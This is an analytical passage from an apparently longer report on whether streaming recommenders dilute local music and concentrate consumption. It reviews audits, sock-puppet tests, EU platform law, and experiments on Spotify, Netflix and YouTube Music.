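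Music Equality, a Bulgarian campaign group, took the study as proof that Spotify is erasing artists from 11 countries in south-east Europe. The group says, "The system does not amplify local culture. It dilutes it. Every time," and adds that this holds for every country (Pedder, *New EU report finds that Spotify's algorithm is "erasing" artists*). The test results in Side-Line support the charge of dilution for some smaller countries that share a language with a larger one, but do not establish it for every country. Side-Line's editor notes that the report doesn't explicitly blame Spotify alone for everything the researchers measured.

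Clarke and colleagues themselves put it more favourably, writing that recommenders may be able to capture "certain localness" when people already listen to national music. Both descriptions would fit a tool that cut the share of local songs in a list from 50% to 30%, with campaigners emphasising the 20-point drop and the company the 30% that remained.

Whether dilution leads to erasure depends on what listeners then choose for themselves. Suppose the share of local music in a recommender's suggestions is always 60% of the share in the listener's previous month of plays, and half of her plays come from those suggestions. She starts with 50% local music. If local songs keep making up half of what she chooses for herself, her overall share falls to 40% after one month and settles at about 36%. If her own choices instead match the previous month's overall mix, her share falls by a fifth every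 month and reaches about 3% after a year. The Commission's test covers a single step, so it can't distinguish these cases.

Music Equality also objects that Spotify has no editors focused on the region, which has over 55 million people. It calls the result "discrimination by outcome" and says that erasure doesn't require intent. This is a moral claim about what a dominant company owes small markets, and one can accept it without believing that the algorithm treats Bulgarian songs differently from others. Pedder also quotes the group's claim that Spotify controls how 60% of Europe's music listeners discover artists. Spotify has 56% of the European streaming market, according to the study, but market share is not the same as control over discovery. In the study's survey, 85% of people said that recommendations from friends and family mattered for finding music, compared with 89% for streaming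 services.

### What charts and surveys add

Clarke and colleagues also counted songs in the top streaming charts. Domestic artists accounted for 24% of entries and artists from other EU countries for 14%, so music from the EU did better at home than in other EU countries. The remaining 62% came from outside the EU, a category that presumably includes British acts.

Charts record what people play, from whatever source, so they can't isolate the influence of recommendations. They also cover only the most successful songs. IMPALA, which represents independent music companies, makes this objection in *NEW EU DISCOVERABILITY STUDY UNDERLINES VALUE OF DIVERSITY* (2026). It rejects the conclusion that domestic artists now dominate national markets, because nobody can infer from the top 200 what happens outside it. A country could have three domestic stars who fill a quarter of its chart and a thousand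 other musicians with almost no listeners. The study's figures suggest how much a chart leaves out, since nearly 80 million of the 184 million tracks available in 2023 had fewer than ten streams.

The survey had just over 400 participants across Europe. Of these, 62% felt that algorithms helped them discover new music, but only 27% agreed that streaming services helped them discover music in other languages, and 42% disagreed. Even if the sample were random, each figure could be off by about five percentage points. That error is too small to explain the gap between 27% and 42%, but the survey is much too small to compare countries, since 400 people spread evenly over the EU would be about 15 per country. People's impressions are also an unreliable guide to what a service recommended, because someone who never sees a Portuguese song can't know whether the service had any she would have liked.

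The researchers found that EU titles typically made up less than 10% of the most popular books on platforms aimed at a global audience. Books by a country's own authors were much more visible on local platforms and on the national storefronts of international ones. Platform design may explain some of this difference, but people who want books by local authors may also be more likely to use a local platform or storefront.

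All these figures depend on which works are counted as local. *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* (2024) re-examined the finding by Lesota and colleagues that some algorithms reduce the share of local music. It used data from a streaming service instead of Last.fm, whose members are not typical listeners. It found different patterns of local listening, and the size of the algorithms' biases changed with the data and with settings that the earlier team had not explored. The paper also warns that incomplete or unreliable labels can mislead. An auditor who misses some local artists in the recommendations will overestimate how much the algorithm reduces the local share.

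### The dispute over Australian music

In a 2025 report for the Australia Institute, a think tank, Spotify's former chief economist Will Page concluded that streaming algorithms were "killing" Australian music. He found that the number of Australian artists among the 10,000 most streamed in the country fell by 30% between 2021 and 2024. He argued that this was because algorithms may recognise language but ignore geography, so Australians seldom get recommendations for local music.

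*Is Spotify's AI 'killing' Australian music?* (Malik and Morrow, 2026) describes a study that tested these claims. Malik and Morrow used Chartmetric, a company that collects data from streaming services, to analyse 2.27 million tracks by 12,333 artists. The sample included 5,000 Spotify playlists, some compiled by editors and others by algorithms, from Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, New Zealand, Ireland and Jamaica. They collected the data in February 2025, with funding from the Victorian Music Development Office.

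Malik and Morrow found no evidence that AI was killing Australian music, but found that it made life harder for artists who weren't yet established. The algorithmic playlists in all the countries closely resembled the American ones, and they drew on only a quarter as many different tracks as the editorial playlists. Established artists made 77% of the American tracks in the sample but only 22% of the Australian ones. They argue that recommenders favour familiar music, which puts most Australian artists at a disadvantage.

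Page's figure describes a change over three years, so the other study's single month of playlists can't confirm or refute it. But the cause can't be identified from the figure. The number of Australian artists in the top 10,000 could fall because algorithms recommend them less, because TikTok exposes Australians to more foreign music, or because the catalogue has grown and more artists from elsewhere compete for the same places. And because this is a count of artists, it could fall by 30% while total listening to Australian music stayed the same.

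Malik and Morrow's comparison of playlists is more direct, but scraping weakens it. If an algorithm gives each of a million people a different playlist of 50 songs, those playlists together might contain far more music than all the editors' playlists combined, even if the few versions that a scraper recorded had many songs in common. The finding that algorithmic playlists contain fewer different tracks may therefore not apply to personalised ones. Editors aren't always an improvement, either. Side-Line reports that the Commission study cites the French media regulator ARCOM, which found a "pronounced linguistic bias towards English in curated playlists".

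Limelight, an Australian arts magazine, gives further figures from the research. Spotify has about nine times as many active users in North America (115 million) as in Australia (12.5 million), but there are 28 times as many established American artists as Australian and New Zealand ones, so audience size alone doesn't account for the gap. American artists were selling worldwide long before recommenders existed, and a system that learns from global listening would reproduce that advantage without adding to it.

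Page's explanation fits part of the Commission's evidence. If recommenders respond to language and ignore geography, local music should do worst in small countries that share a language with a large one. That is where the Commission's researchers found output well below input, and Australia is in the same position relative to the United States. This pattern makes the explanation more plausible, but a direct test would compare a recommender's results for identical listening histories from accounts in Sydney and Chicago.

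### Twelve imaginary listeners

Many tests on recorded data find that algorithms favour popular artists, but the same may not be true of commercial services. Turnbull and colleagues tested both in *Exploring Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation Models and Commercial Steaming Services* (2022). They first ran three algorithms on Last.fm data from the 3,000 users whom Kowald and colleagues had studied. The algorithms recommended more popular artists than the users had played, with popularity lifts of 160% to 245%. The most accurate algorithm had the highest lift of the three. Simply recommending the most popular artists gave a lift of 617%.

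They then created 12 sock-puppet accounts on each of Spotify, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. Each account imitated a real Last.fm user by following that person's ten favourite artists and playing each artist's top song once. The next day, the researchers opened the mixes the service had generated and noted the first ten artists who weren't already in the profile. They measured each artist's popularity by Spotify's score from 0 to 100 and by the share of the 3,000 Last.fm users who had played the artist.

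| Service | Lift by Spotify's score | Lift by Last.fm users |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify | 0% | −22% |
| Amazon Music | −13% | −32% |
| YouTube Music | 6% | −12% |

Neither measure showed evidence that the services pushed people towards more popular artists. This result counts against the assumption that commercial recommenders behave like the algorithms researchers download and test. A company may combine many sources of recommendations, cap how often popular artists appear or promote discovery.

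However, this is weak evidence that the services have no popularity bias. Each service's result is based on 120 recommended artists. For the four YouTube accounts with niche tastes, the average score rose about 10%, from 52.8 to 58.0, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The accounts also had only one day of history, so the test couldn't detect a bias that builds up over months of feedback.

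Both measures of popularity also have problems. Spotify's score can't exceed 100, so the largest possible lift from a starting average of 52.8 is 89%. The most accurate algorithm's lift of 245% couldn't occur on this scale, so the comparison makes the services look better. The Last.fm measure has no such ceiling, but its data ends in 2014 and the researchers ran the test around 2021. An artist whose career began after 2014, such as Billie Eilish, would appear to have no listeners, so recommendations of recent stars would count as obscure. A repeat with current listening figures and several hundred accounts would be far more informative.

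### Twenty bots watch Netflix

Grégoire Bideau and Steven Tallec, researchers at the Sorbonne in Paris, used more active sock puppets to find out whether Netflix's recommender hides European films and series, as many people in the industry assumed. They describe their study, *Algorithmic Panic*, in the Cineuropa interview *Grégoire Bideau and Steven Tallec*.

The researchers set up 20 small computers in France, each with its own Netflix account, and had each one play titles for three hours a day over eight days. Ten played only European titles and ten played only titles from elsewhere, in random order. Once a day, each computer recorded every title on its homepage and the title's position. The researchers had already matched the titles in Netflix's French catalogue to the film database IMDb to find out which countries had produced them.

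The number of European works on the homepage declined slightly over the eight days for the accounts that never watched any. It rose for the accounts that watched only European works, but their homepages still offered plenty of other titles. Bideau and Tallec conclude that people had greatly overestimated the recommender's influence on the visibility of European works.

Tallec points out that "European" isn't a genre. A Danish crime series and a French comedy appeal to different people, so Netflix will recommend some European title to almost anyone. This makes the test less sensitive to other biases. If Netflix promoted British and French productions and rarely recommended Bulgarian ones, the European total might hardly change. Tests of single languages or countries, which the pair planned to run next, could detect such a bias.

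The results seem to conflict with the Commission's finding that a music recommender returned almost no local songs unless its input included some. One reason may be that a recommender is less likely to leave out a whole continent's output than one country's. Netflix's homepage also has room for many rows of titles, so it can include some that a viewer has shown no interest in, while a short list of songs doesn't have room for them. The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive also requires video services to give European works prominence and at least 30% of their catalogues, but the EU has no equivalent rule for music. Bideau and Tallec can't tell whether the rule kept European titles on the homepage, because all 20 accounts were in a country where it applies. They suggest repeating the test in Britain and the United States, but those countries' catalogues and audiences differ as well.

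### Telling bias from demand

None of these audits can determine whether an artist gets little exposure because the service is biased or because few people want to hear the music. Comparing recommendations with past listening helps, but earlier recommendations influenced that listening. Economists developed a different approach, called an outcome test, to detect discrimination in decisions such as lending. If a bank demands more of applicants from one group, the members of that group who get loans should repay them more often than other borrowers, because only the safest were approved.

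Luis Aguiar, Joel Waldfogel and Sarah Waldfogel applied this idea to Spotify in *Playlisting Favorites* (2021). They studied New Music Friday, a weekly playlist of new releases that Spotify's editors in each country rank. They treated a song's position as the editors' estimate of how well it would do. If songs from one group later do better than other songs in the same position, the editors were holding that group to a higher standard.

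Suppose that songs in fifth place by major-label artists later get 60,000 streams on average, and songs in fifth place by independent artists get 40,000. The boost from being fifth should be about the same for both groups, so it can't explain the gap. Major-label songs therefore had to be more promising to reach the same position, which means the editors favoured independents.

Using rankings from 2017, the three economists found that Spotify's editors favoured music from independent labels, and found some evidence that they favoured women too. Many people in the industry had suspected that Spotify favoured the major labels, which had held shares in the company, and that it disadvantaged women. The findings fit the view of Clarke and colleagues that editorial curation can meaningfully boost female and independent artists.

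The conclusion depends on what else affects a song's success, such as the advertising and radio campaigns that major labels pay for. If the two songs in fifth place would each get 40,000 streams from listeners who came across them on Spotify, and the major label's campaign added another 20,000, the editors could have judged both songs correctly by how much listeners would like them, and the test would still show a bias towards independents. Adjusting for this would require marketing figures, which labels rarely publish.

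The test can also miss harm to a group that comes from listeners' prejudice. If many listeners skip songs by women, editors who aim for streams will correctly expect women's songs to do worse and rank them lower. Songs by women and men at the same position would then do equally well, and the test would find no bias, because it checks only whether editors departed from demand, not whether that demand is fair. Editors may also have good reasons to depart from demand. If they set a slightly lower bar for unknown artists so that listeners hear something new, the test counts this as bias, though many people would call it good editing.

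Average save rates can also mislead an auditor who knows which songs made the list but not their order. Suppose editors accept any song that they expect at least 10% of listeners to save. The independent songs that qualify have rates of 10%, 11% and 12%, while the major-label songs have rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. An auditor comparing the averages, 11% and 20%, might conclude that independent songs faced a lower threshold, although it was 10% for every song. Comparing songs in the same position on the list largely avoids this problem.

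The published results concern human editors in 2017, so they don't show whether Spotify's algorithms favour anyone today. Auditors could run the same test on an algorithm if the company released its predicted scores and data on what listeners then did. For instance, they could take local and American songs that the recommender had rated equally for the same kind of Australian listener, and check whether those listeners finished or saved the local ones more often. If they did, the recommender was underrating local music.

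### Asking users about their own feeds

An outcome test still measures success by plays or streams. To find out whether a recommender gives people what they say they want, auditors have to ask them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues did this on Twitter using a browser extension.

In February 2023, 806 people installed the extension, which collected the posts that Twitter's algorithm had placed at the top of their timelines. It also collected the latest posts from accounts they followed. Participants then answered questions about posts from both sets, including how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it. Because every participant rated both sets, differences between people couldn't distort the comparison.

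Of the political posts the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological set, and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38%. People said that these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but not its political posts. The algorithm was therefore selecting what people would react to, which for politics differed from what they said they wanted.

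The team also tried ranking the posts by people's stated preferences. This reduced anger and hostility, but it tended to remove posts from the other side and so may have reinforced echo chambers, which some people would consider just as serious a problem.

The study's chronological baseline isn't neutral, since it favours accounts that post often. The participants were volunteers, and X has since replaced the algorithm they tested. But unlike the other audits in this section, the study compares the recommender with the judgements of the people it serves. A music version could mix songs from autoplay with songs from a listener's saved albums or a friend's playlist, then ask her which ones she was glad to hear, without telling her where they came from. The choice of comparison would need more thought, because music has no obvious equivalent of the chronological feed.

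### What European law requires

Outside auditors depend heavily on what companies allow. In 2021 AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research group, ended an Instagram study that relied on volunteers' browser extensions, after what it described as threats from Facebook. The EU's Digital Services Act strengthens researchers' position with at least some services.

The Act requires online platforms, except small companies, to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommenders use and why some count for more than others. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties once the Commission designates them as very large. They must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Every year they must assess the risks their services pose to society, including risks from the design of their recommenders, and pay for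 an independent audit of whether they comply with the Act. They must also let researchers use public data, and since October 2025 approved researchers have been able to request internal data to study those risks. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

These stricter rules mostly do not cover music. YouTube is on the list of very large platforms, but by the end of 2025 the Commission had not designated Spotify, Deezer or Netflix. The reason may be the Act's definition of an online platform as a service that stores material at its users' request and makes it available to the public. This clearly describes YouTube but is a poorer description of a catalogue licensed from record labels, although podcasts and playlists that users upload may qualify.

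Even where the stricter rules apply, they may not help researchers studying local music. Researchers can request internal data only to investigate the kinds of risk the Act covers, such as illegal content, harm to fundamental rights and threats to elections. The Act doesn't name cultural diversity as one of these risks, so researchers would have to connect it to a right the Act does name, such as freedom of expression or protection from discrimination.

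The audits required by law also differ from those that researchers carry out. The companies published the first ones in late 2024. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. A positive opinion on the duty to explain ranking criteria means that the platform described its criteria properly, so a platform would deserve one even if the recommender it clearly described ignored every artist with fewer than 1,000 listeners.

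The Digital Markets Act, which applies to a few dominant companies that the Commission calls gatekeepers, covers ranking more fully. In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) take independent advice to the user as their benchmark and list fifteen other objectives, including commercial ones, that can lead a platform to depart from it. They conclude that the Act's rules on ranking, data and transparency constrain how recommenders are designed, although the Act doesn't regulate the power to steer users as such. One of those rules bars gatekeepers from ranking their own products above competitors' in certain services. This could help Spotify against Apple, which runs both an app store and a rival music service, but it doesn't protect one singer from losing exposure to another.

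Clarke and colleagues recommend more transparency about algorithms and better data for monitoring them, and IMPALA reports that they also want policymakers to explore ways of giving European works more prominence. In its slides, ECSA calls for researchers to have access to platforms' data and to tools for auditing the platforms. Until a law requires music services to provide this access, people's right to their own data is the most useful legal route, since it applies to services of every size. It is less clear whether that right covers data on songs that a service offered and the listener ignored, which auditors would need to measure exposure. *End-user Algorithmic Auditing for Music Discoverability*, by Porcaro, Gómez and Catarci, sets out a research agenda for audits in which listeners take part.

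## Experiments on working platforms

Audits record what a platform recommends, but they can't show what people would have played if it had recommended something else. Suppose that people who use autoplay hear fewer artists than people who choose every song. Autoplay may narrow their listening, or people who want only one kind of music may be more likely to turn it on. An experimenter can separate these explanations by deciding at random who gets autoplay. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, even things nobody measured. A difference in their listening that is too large to be chance must then come from autoplay.

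### Eight histories of the same 48 songs

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran an early experiment of this kind on Music Lab, a website they built for it. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, they wanted to explain why hits are so much more successful than other songs and yet so hard to predict. Between October 2004 and March 2005 they recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website popular with American teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors who played a song rated it from one to five stars and could then download it for free.

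A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this larger group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. They could therefore watch the same songs succeed or fail eight times with the same kind of audience. They measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among the visitors who saw no counts.

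They ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world. The first time, every visitor saw the songs in a grid in random order. The second time, visitors who saw the counts got a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the visitors who chose independently, and the inequality was greater in the second experiment.

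Success also became less predictable. Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between pairs of worlds. For example, a song with 10%, 4% and 1% of downloads in three worlds differs by 6, 9 and 3 percentage points, or 6 on average. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

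In the first experiment, a world had only about 17 downloads per song, so some of the variation between worlds was luck. To allow for this, the researchers randomly split the independent visitors into halves 1,000 times, each half about the size of a world. The halves differed from each other less than the worlds did, so seeing the counts must have caused some of the variation.

The comparison between the two experiments is weaker evidence. Women and girls were 36% of participants in the first and 74% in the second. Sorting the songs by downloads also gave popular ones a better position, so people may simply have started at the top of the list.

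Music Lab is strong evidence that showing people what is popular can turn a lucky start into a hit, as in the two-song simulation. But everyone in a world saw the same counts, so the experiment can't show what happens when a service gives each listener a different list. Salganik notes on his project page, *musiclab*, that the anonymised data are public, so anyone can reanalyse the results.

### Podcasts on Spotify

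Spotify tested personalised lists in 2019, when it was trying to interest music listeners in podcasts. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analysed the results for 852,937 premium subscribers in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast. For two weeks, the app's home screen showed them a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try". For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts from each person's music history and demographic details. The other group saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their gender, age group and country.

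The personalised shelf increased podcast streams by 28.90%. The increase came from people who would otherwise have played no podcasts. Among those who played at least one, the average person's mix of podcast categories was 11.51% less diverse, and the differences between people's mixes grew by 5.96%. Holtz and colleagues call this combination Balkanisation.

These two results partly reflect the same change. Suppose Ana and Bo each play one comedy podcast and one news podcast. If Ana switches to two comedies and Bo to two news podcasts, each has a narrower mix and their mixes differ more, although together they still play two of each. The Gini coefficient for the 1,000 most-played podcasts fell from 0.692 to 0.642, which is clearer evidence that listening spread out.

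The fall in individual diversity is less certain. The personalised shelf led more people to start listening, so the listeners in the two groups were different kinds of people, and comparing only listeners loses the benefit of random assignment. Across all users, diversity rose by 21.16%, but mainly because people who play nothing score zero and fewer people played nothing. Holtz and colleagues therefore used age, gender and time on Spotify to estimate who would have played a podcast with either shelf, and found that diversity fell for them too. This estimate is reliable only if those three characteristics capture the relevant differences between people.

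The measure also depends on how podcasters label their shows. A single podcast with four category tags counts as more diverse listening than two podcasts tagged only "True Crime". These tags matter more when people play few podcasts, and those who started listening only because of the personalised shelf played about 1.5 on average. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall in diversity comes from differences in tags.

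People with the personalised shelf also played 10.47% more podcasts from other parts of the app, which the researchers take as a sign that recommendations may change what people seek out. But the effects shrank quickly or disappeared once the test ended.

An earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2019) found almost the opposite. Recommendations left individuals' purchases at least as varied, and perhaps more varied, but made overall sales more concentrated. Holtz and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because they used different algorithms, settings and measures. The measures can't be the whole explanation, because podcast listening also became more spread out by the Gini coefficient, which is common in studies of sales. The control groups probably matter more. Lee and Hosanagar tested the introduction of a recommender. Spotify's control group already had one, but it showed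 the same ten podcasts to everyone of the same age group, gender and country, so almost any personalised list would have spread listening more widely.

### Songs people choose and songs Spotify chooses

Spotify has published a much larger comparison for music, but it is observational, meaning nobody assigned listeners to one kind of listening or the other. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, examined about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million premium users in July 2019. They measured how similar each person's songs were, treating songs as similar if they tend to appear on the same playlists. By this measure, someone who plays two Beatles songs has narrower taste than someone who plays a funk song and a Gregorian chant, whereas entropy would rate the two listeners the same.

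When people searched for music or played their own collections and other users' playlists, their listening was typically much more diverse than when Spotify chose the songs. People whose listening became more diverse over time also tended to choose more of their music themselves.

This doesn't show that recommendations narrow anyone's taste. A radio station that Spotify builds around one song will play similar songs, and people may turn it on for that reason. Anderson and colleagues also counted curated playlists as chosen by the service, so algorithms may not account for the whole gap. If someone discovers a song through a recommendation and saves it, later plays from their collection count as their own choice.

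The team ran one randomised test, which showed that ranking recommendations by relevance mattered more to people with narrow tastes than to people with broad ones. The test measured who responds to recommendations, so it leaves open whether recommendations made those people's tastes narrow.

### Sixty days on Netflix

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days between February and April 2025, which was ten times the size of Spotify's podcast test and lasted four times as long. In this holdback experiment, one group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every update Netflix released. In these routine updates, engineers changed the structure of the ranking model, its training data and the weights on actions such as plays and ratings, and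 added specialised rankers for parts of the app. None of the changes was designed to promote titles based on their popularity.

| Measure | Effect of the updates |
|---|---|
| Concentration of recommendations (HHI) | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays (HHI) | −1.2% |
| Viewing hours | +0.37% |
| Number of plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played per person | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |

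To illustrate the first two figures, suppose that recommendations and plays were each initially as concentrated as if spread evenly over 100 titles. After the updates, the equivalent would be about 106 titles for recommendations and 101 for plays. Plays changed less because people also search for titles, continue series they have started and ignore many recommendations.

Aridor and colleagues divided the catalogue by number of plays into the top 5% of titles, the next 45% and the bottom half. Recommendations and plays shifted from the top titles to the middle group, while the bottom half gained almost nothing.

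The increase in viewing, about one extra day for every 480 days on which someone already watched, is small but plausible for two months of routine work. Aridor and colleagues estimate that this is roughly 5% of what Netflix would lose by going back to the kind of algorithm it used ten years ago.

It is less clear whether people watched things that suited them better. They watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour (or to the end, if shorter) and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. But both fell slightly as a share of all the titles they started. The researchers think better recommendations led people to try extra titles that they liked less. People's later choices also tend to suit them less well than their earlier ones in the data, which fits this explanation. After allowing for the extra titles, the team couldn't tell whether the match between people and titles had improved or worsened.

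### Why middling titles gained

Aridor and colleagues explain the shift with a mathematical model. A viewer *i* gets from title *j* a utility of

*U*ᵢⱼ = *μ*ⱼ + *θ*ᵢⱼ,

where *μ* is the title's general appeal and *θ* is the viewer's personal taste for it. There are three titles: a superstar, a middling one and a niche one. The recommender shows each viewer one title. If it recognises that the viewer's favourite is the middling or niche title, it shows that one, and otherwise it falls back on the superstar. If *p* is the share of viewers who like a title best and *q* is the chance that the recommender recognises this, the middling and niche titles each get a share *p* × *q* of recommendations. The superstar gets the rest.

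Suppose there are 1,000 viewers, and an update makes the recommender better at recognising fans of the middling title but hardly better at recognising fans of the niche one.

| Title | Viewers who like it best | Recognised before | Recognised after | Recommendations before | Recommendations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superstar | 500 | 100% | 100% | 790 | 749 |
| Middling | 400 | 50% | 60% | 200 | 240 |
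| Niche | 100 | 10% | 11% | 10 | 11 |

The superstar loses 41 recommendations, all of which had gone to people who preferred something else. The middling title gains 40 because the old recommender often missed its large audience, and there is enough viewing data for a better recommender to find it. The niche title has too little data, and even a big improvement in recognising its fans would affect few people.

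The main model assumes that moderately popular titles gain most. In an appendix, Aridor and colleagues derive this from a recommender whose information is noisier for less popular titles, but the result holds only for recommenders of intermediate quality. Improving a poor recommender benefits superstars most, while improving an excellent one benefits niche titles most. Since gains for any of the three groups would fit some level of quality, one experiment can't test the explanation very well. A stronger test would be to run the same kind of experiment on a new service with little data, where the model predicts that superstars would gain first.

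The model may be discouraging for most musicians. A song with a few hundred listeners generates far less data than a moderately popular film on Netflix. If the model also applies to music, improvements like these will do little for that song until it gains more listeners some other way.

### Why simulations predicted more concentration

In simulations such as the one by Mansoury and colleagues, recommendations became more concentrated on popular films with each round, whereas on Netflix a better recommender made them less concentrated. Both findings can be correct, partly because the algorithms differ. Zielnicki and colleagues used their model of viewers' choices to estimate what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender with a simpler one.

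| Replacement | Engagement | HHI of viewing | Gini of viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

Matrix factorisation is the approach Netflix used ten years ago and a standard choice in simulations. By this estimate, it would concentrate viewing almost as much as showing everyone the same hits. The researchers used a basic, untuned version, so Netflix's actual system at the time may have done better. They checked the model behind these figures against an experiment in which Netflix showed certain kinds of title more or less often to groups of about a million users each. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with their actual choices.

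Another difference is that a simulation usually follows one recommender over time, while Netflix compared two over the same period. So viewing could have become more concentrated in both groups during the 60 days, but less so in the group with the updates.

A platform experiment can also miss part of the feedback loop. In Music Lab, each world had its own history, so an early lead in one world couldn't affect another. Netflix's two groups shared a catalogue and a culture, so if the updates made a series popular, people in the other group could hear about it from friends or the press, which would make the groups more alike. Recommenders can also carry effects between groups, because companies often train one model on data from everyone. According to *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026), large ranking models can't be trained on the small amount of data from one experimental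 group.

Netflix's result shows that better recommendations don't always concentrate consumption, but it doesn't establish that they always spread it out. Yandex's Sona, for instance, increased listening time while covering less of the catalogue than the system it replaced.

### Six remedies on YouTube Music

Netflix tested all its updates together, so the results can't show which of them spread viewing. Ranganathan and colleagues, who work at Google, tested changes separately on the homepage of YouTube Music. They compared six remedies and one combination with the existing system, with millions of daily visitors in each group. The tests lasted two weeks, except for the test of the combination, which lasted one.

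The researchers distinguish new releases, which came out in the past seven days, from novel music, which the listener has never played on the service, however old it is. In the table, a dash means that chance could explain the result. The row for an unused uncertainty estimate is an additional check, which they don't count among the six remedies.

| Change | New releases, 1-day engagement | New releases, 7-day engagement | Novel music | Artist diversity | Homepage engagement |
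|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boost the scores of new releases | – | – | – | – | −0.28% |
| Mix music of different ages | – | – | – | −1.17% | – |
| Give recent days more weight in training | – | – | +0.91% | −0.27% | – |
| Correct for screen position | – | −3.39% | +4.70% | +0.79% | – |
| Estimate uncertainty but don't use it | +5.32% | +1.87% | – | – | – |
| Boost items the model is uncertain about | +7.75% | +3.30% | – | −0.95% | – |
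| Give uncertain items more weight in training | +4.33% | – | −1.46% | +0.17% | −0.40% |
| Correct for position and give uncertain items more weight | – | −3.41% | +2.92% | +0.90% | −0.43% |

A few of the smaller effects may still be due to chance. At the usual 95% confidence level, about one comparison in 20 will seem to show an effect when there is none, and the researchers made 48 comparisons. They also report the combination's gain for novel music as 1.85% in one place and 2.92% in another, but both figures are smaller than the gain from correcting for position alone.

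Raising the scores of new releases on YouTube Music made them appear much more often in the first few days, but the increase then disappeared. The platform automatically demotes items that people see and don't click. Its ranking model also retrains continuously on the past four weeks of data, so it learned that the boosted songs were getting few clicks per appearance.

An invented example shows how retraining can cancel a boost. Suppose the model predicts that 10% of people will click on a new song, and the service raises its score by a fifth, from 10 to 12. The song now reaches listeners who are less interested, and only 8% click. After retraining, the model predicts 8%, and the same boost gives a score of 9.6, which is lower than the original 10.

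Correcting for screen position addresses a different problem, which is that people click on the first item partly because it comes first. A model that ignores position will therefore overrate whatever usually appears there, which on this homepage is often music the listener already knows. The engineers added a small component that estimates the effect of position and device during training, then removed it when the model ranked music for users. The 20% of items with the fewest impressions appeared 9.2% more often, and people played more novel music from a wider range of artists. The absolute increase in impressions was still very small because those items started with so few. If they had been getting one in every 1,000 impressions, they would now get 1.09 in every 1,000.

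The same correction reduced seven-day engagement with new releases by 3.39%. Ranganathan and colleagues explain that new songs by popular artists had benefited from the bias that the correction removed. Obscure older songs gained because the log contains some evidence that people like them, which the corrected model weights more heavily, but the log has no such evidence for new songs by unknown artists.

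Whether this is a good trade-off depends on who ought to get more exposure. Someone who thinks stars' new singles already get too much attention might welcome the fall, while a debut artist might not. The published figures don't separate new releases by stars from those by newcomers, so they can't show whether debut artists lost exposure.

The largest gains for new releases came from boosting items for which the model's predictions were uncertain. But adding the part of the model that estimates uncertainty, without using its estimates for ranking, raised one-day engagement with new releases by 5.32%. The researchers can't fully explain this. The 7.75% gain from the boost may therefore come more from a side effect of training than from deliberate exploration, and the margins of error for the two figures overlap.

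All the remedies changed only how the service ranked its shortlist, so they couldn't help a song that wasn't on it. The team also tried weighting the training data by the chance that people had been shown each item, the standard correction in offline research, but training became unstable and they never tested this method on users.

### The missing comparison and the measure of success

None of the experiments on Spotify, Netflix and YouTube Music compares a recommender with having no recommender. The closest is an estimate for Netflix, which suggests that its current recommender makes viewing slightly more concentrated than random recommendations would. But random titles are still recommendations, though bad ones. Without any recommendations, people might rely on searches, charts and friends, which could concentrate viewing more. Streaming companies have little reason to test this, since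 even random recommendations would reduce engagement on Netflix by an estimated 16%.

The tests are also short compared with the years over which people's tastes and artists' careers develop. The effects on Netflix held steady or grew over the 60 days, which is some evidence that they weren't just a reaction to novelty. Ranganathan and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks is too short to see whether discovering new music keeps people on the service or broadens what they listen to.

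The Netflix study was written entirely by Netflix employees, and the podcast study mostly by Spotify employees. Netflix's researchers did report an unflattering result, the slight fall in the share of positive ratings. The bigger worry is which experiments companies choose to publish. Netflix runs holdback tests periodically, and outsiders can't know whether the one from early 2025 is typical. If Netflix published the change in concentration from every such test, outsiders could check.

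The published results also show little about which artists gain, because none are broken down by creators' gender or country, or by the size of their label. For example, the titles that replaced the biggest hits on Netflix could all come from the same country or the same large studios.

The experiments mostly judge success by engagement, which assumes that people benefit from watching or listening more. Aridor and colleagues treat an increase in engagement as the key test of whether their shift towards middling titles is an improvement. But in their own model, engagement can rise while viewers become worse off, because recommending a title gives it a bonus that makes people more likely to choose it. Suppose that doing something else is worth 0 to a viewer, the middling title −1 and the superstar −4, and that the bonus is 2. If Netflix recommends the superstar, its appeal is −2, so she does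 something else. If Netflix recommends the middling title, its appeal is 1, so she watches it, although doing something else would have been worth more to her.

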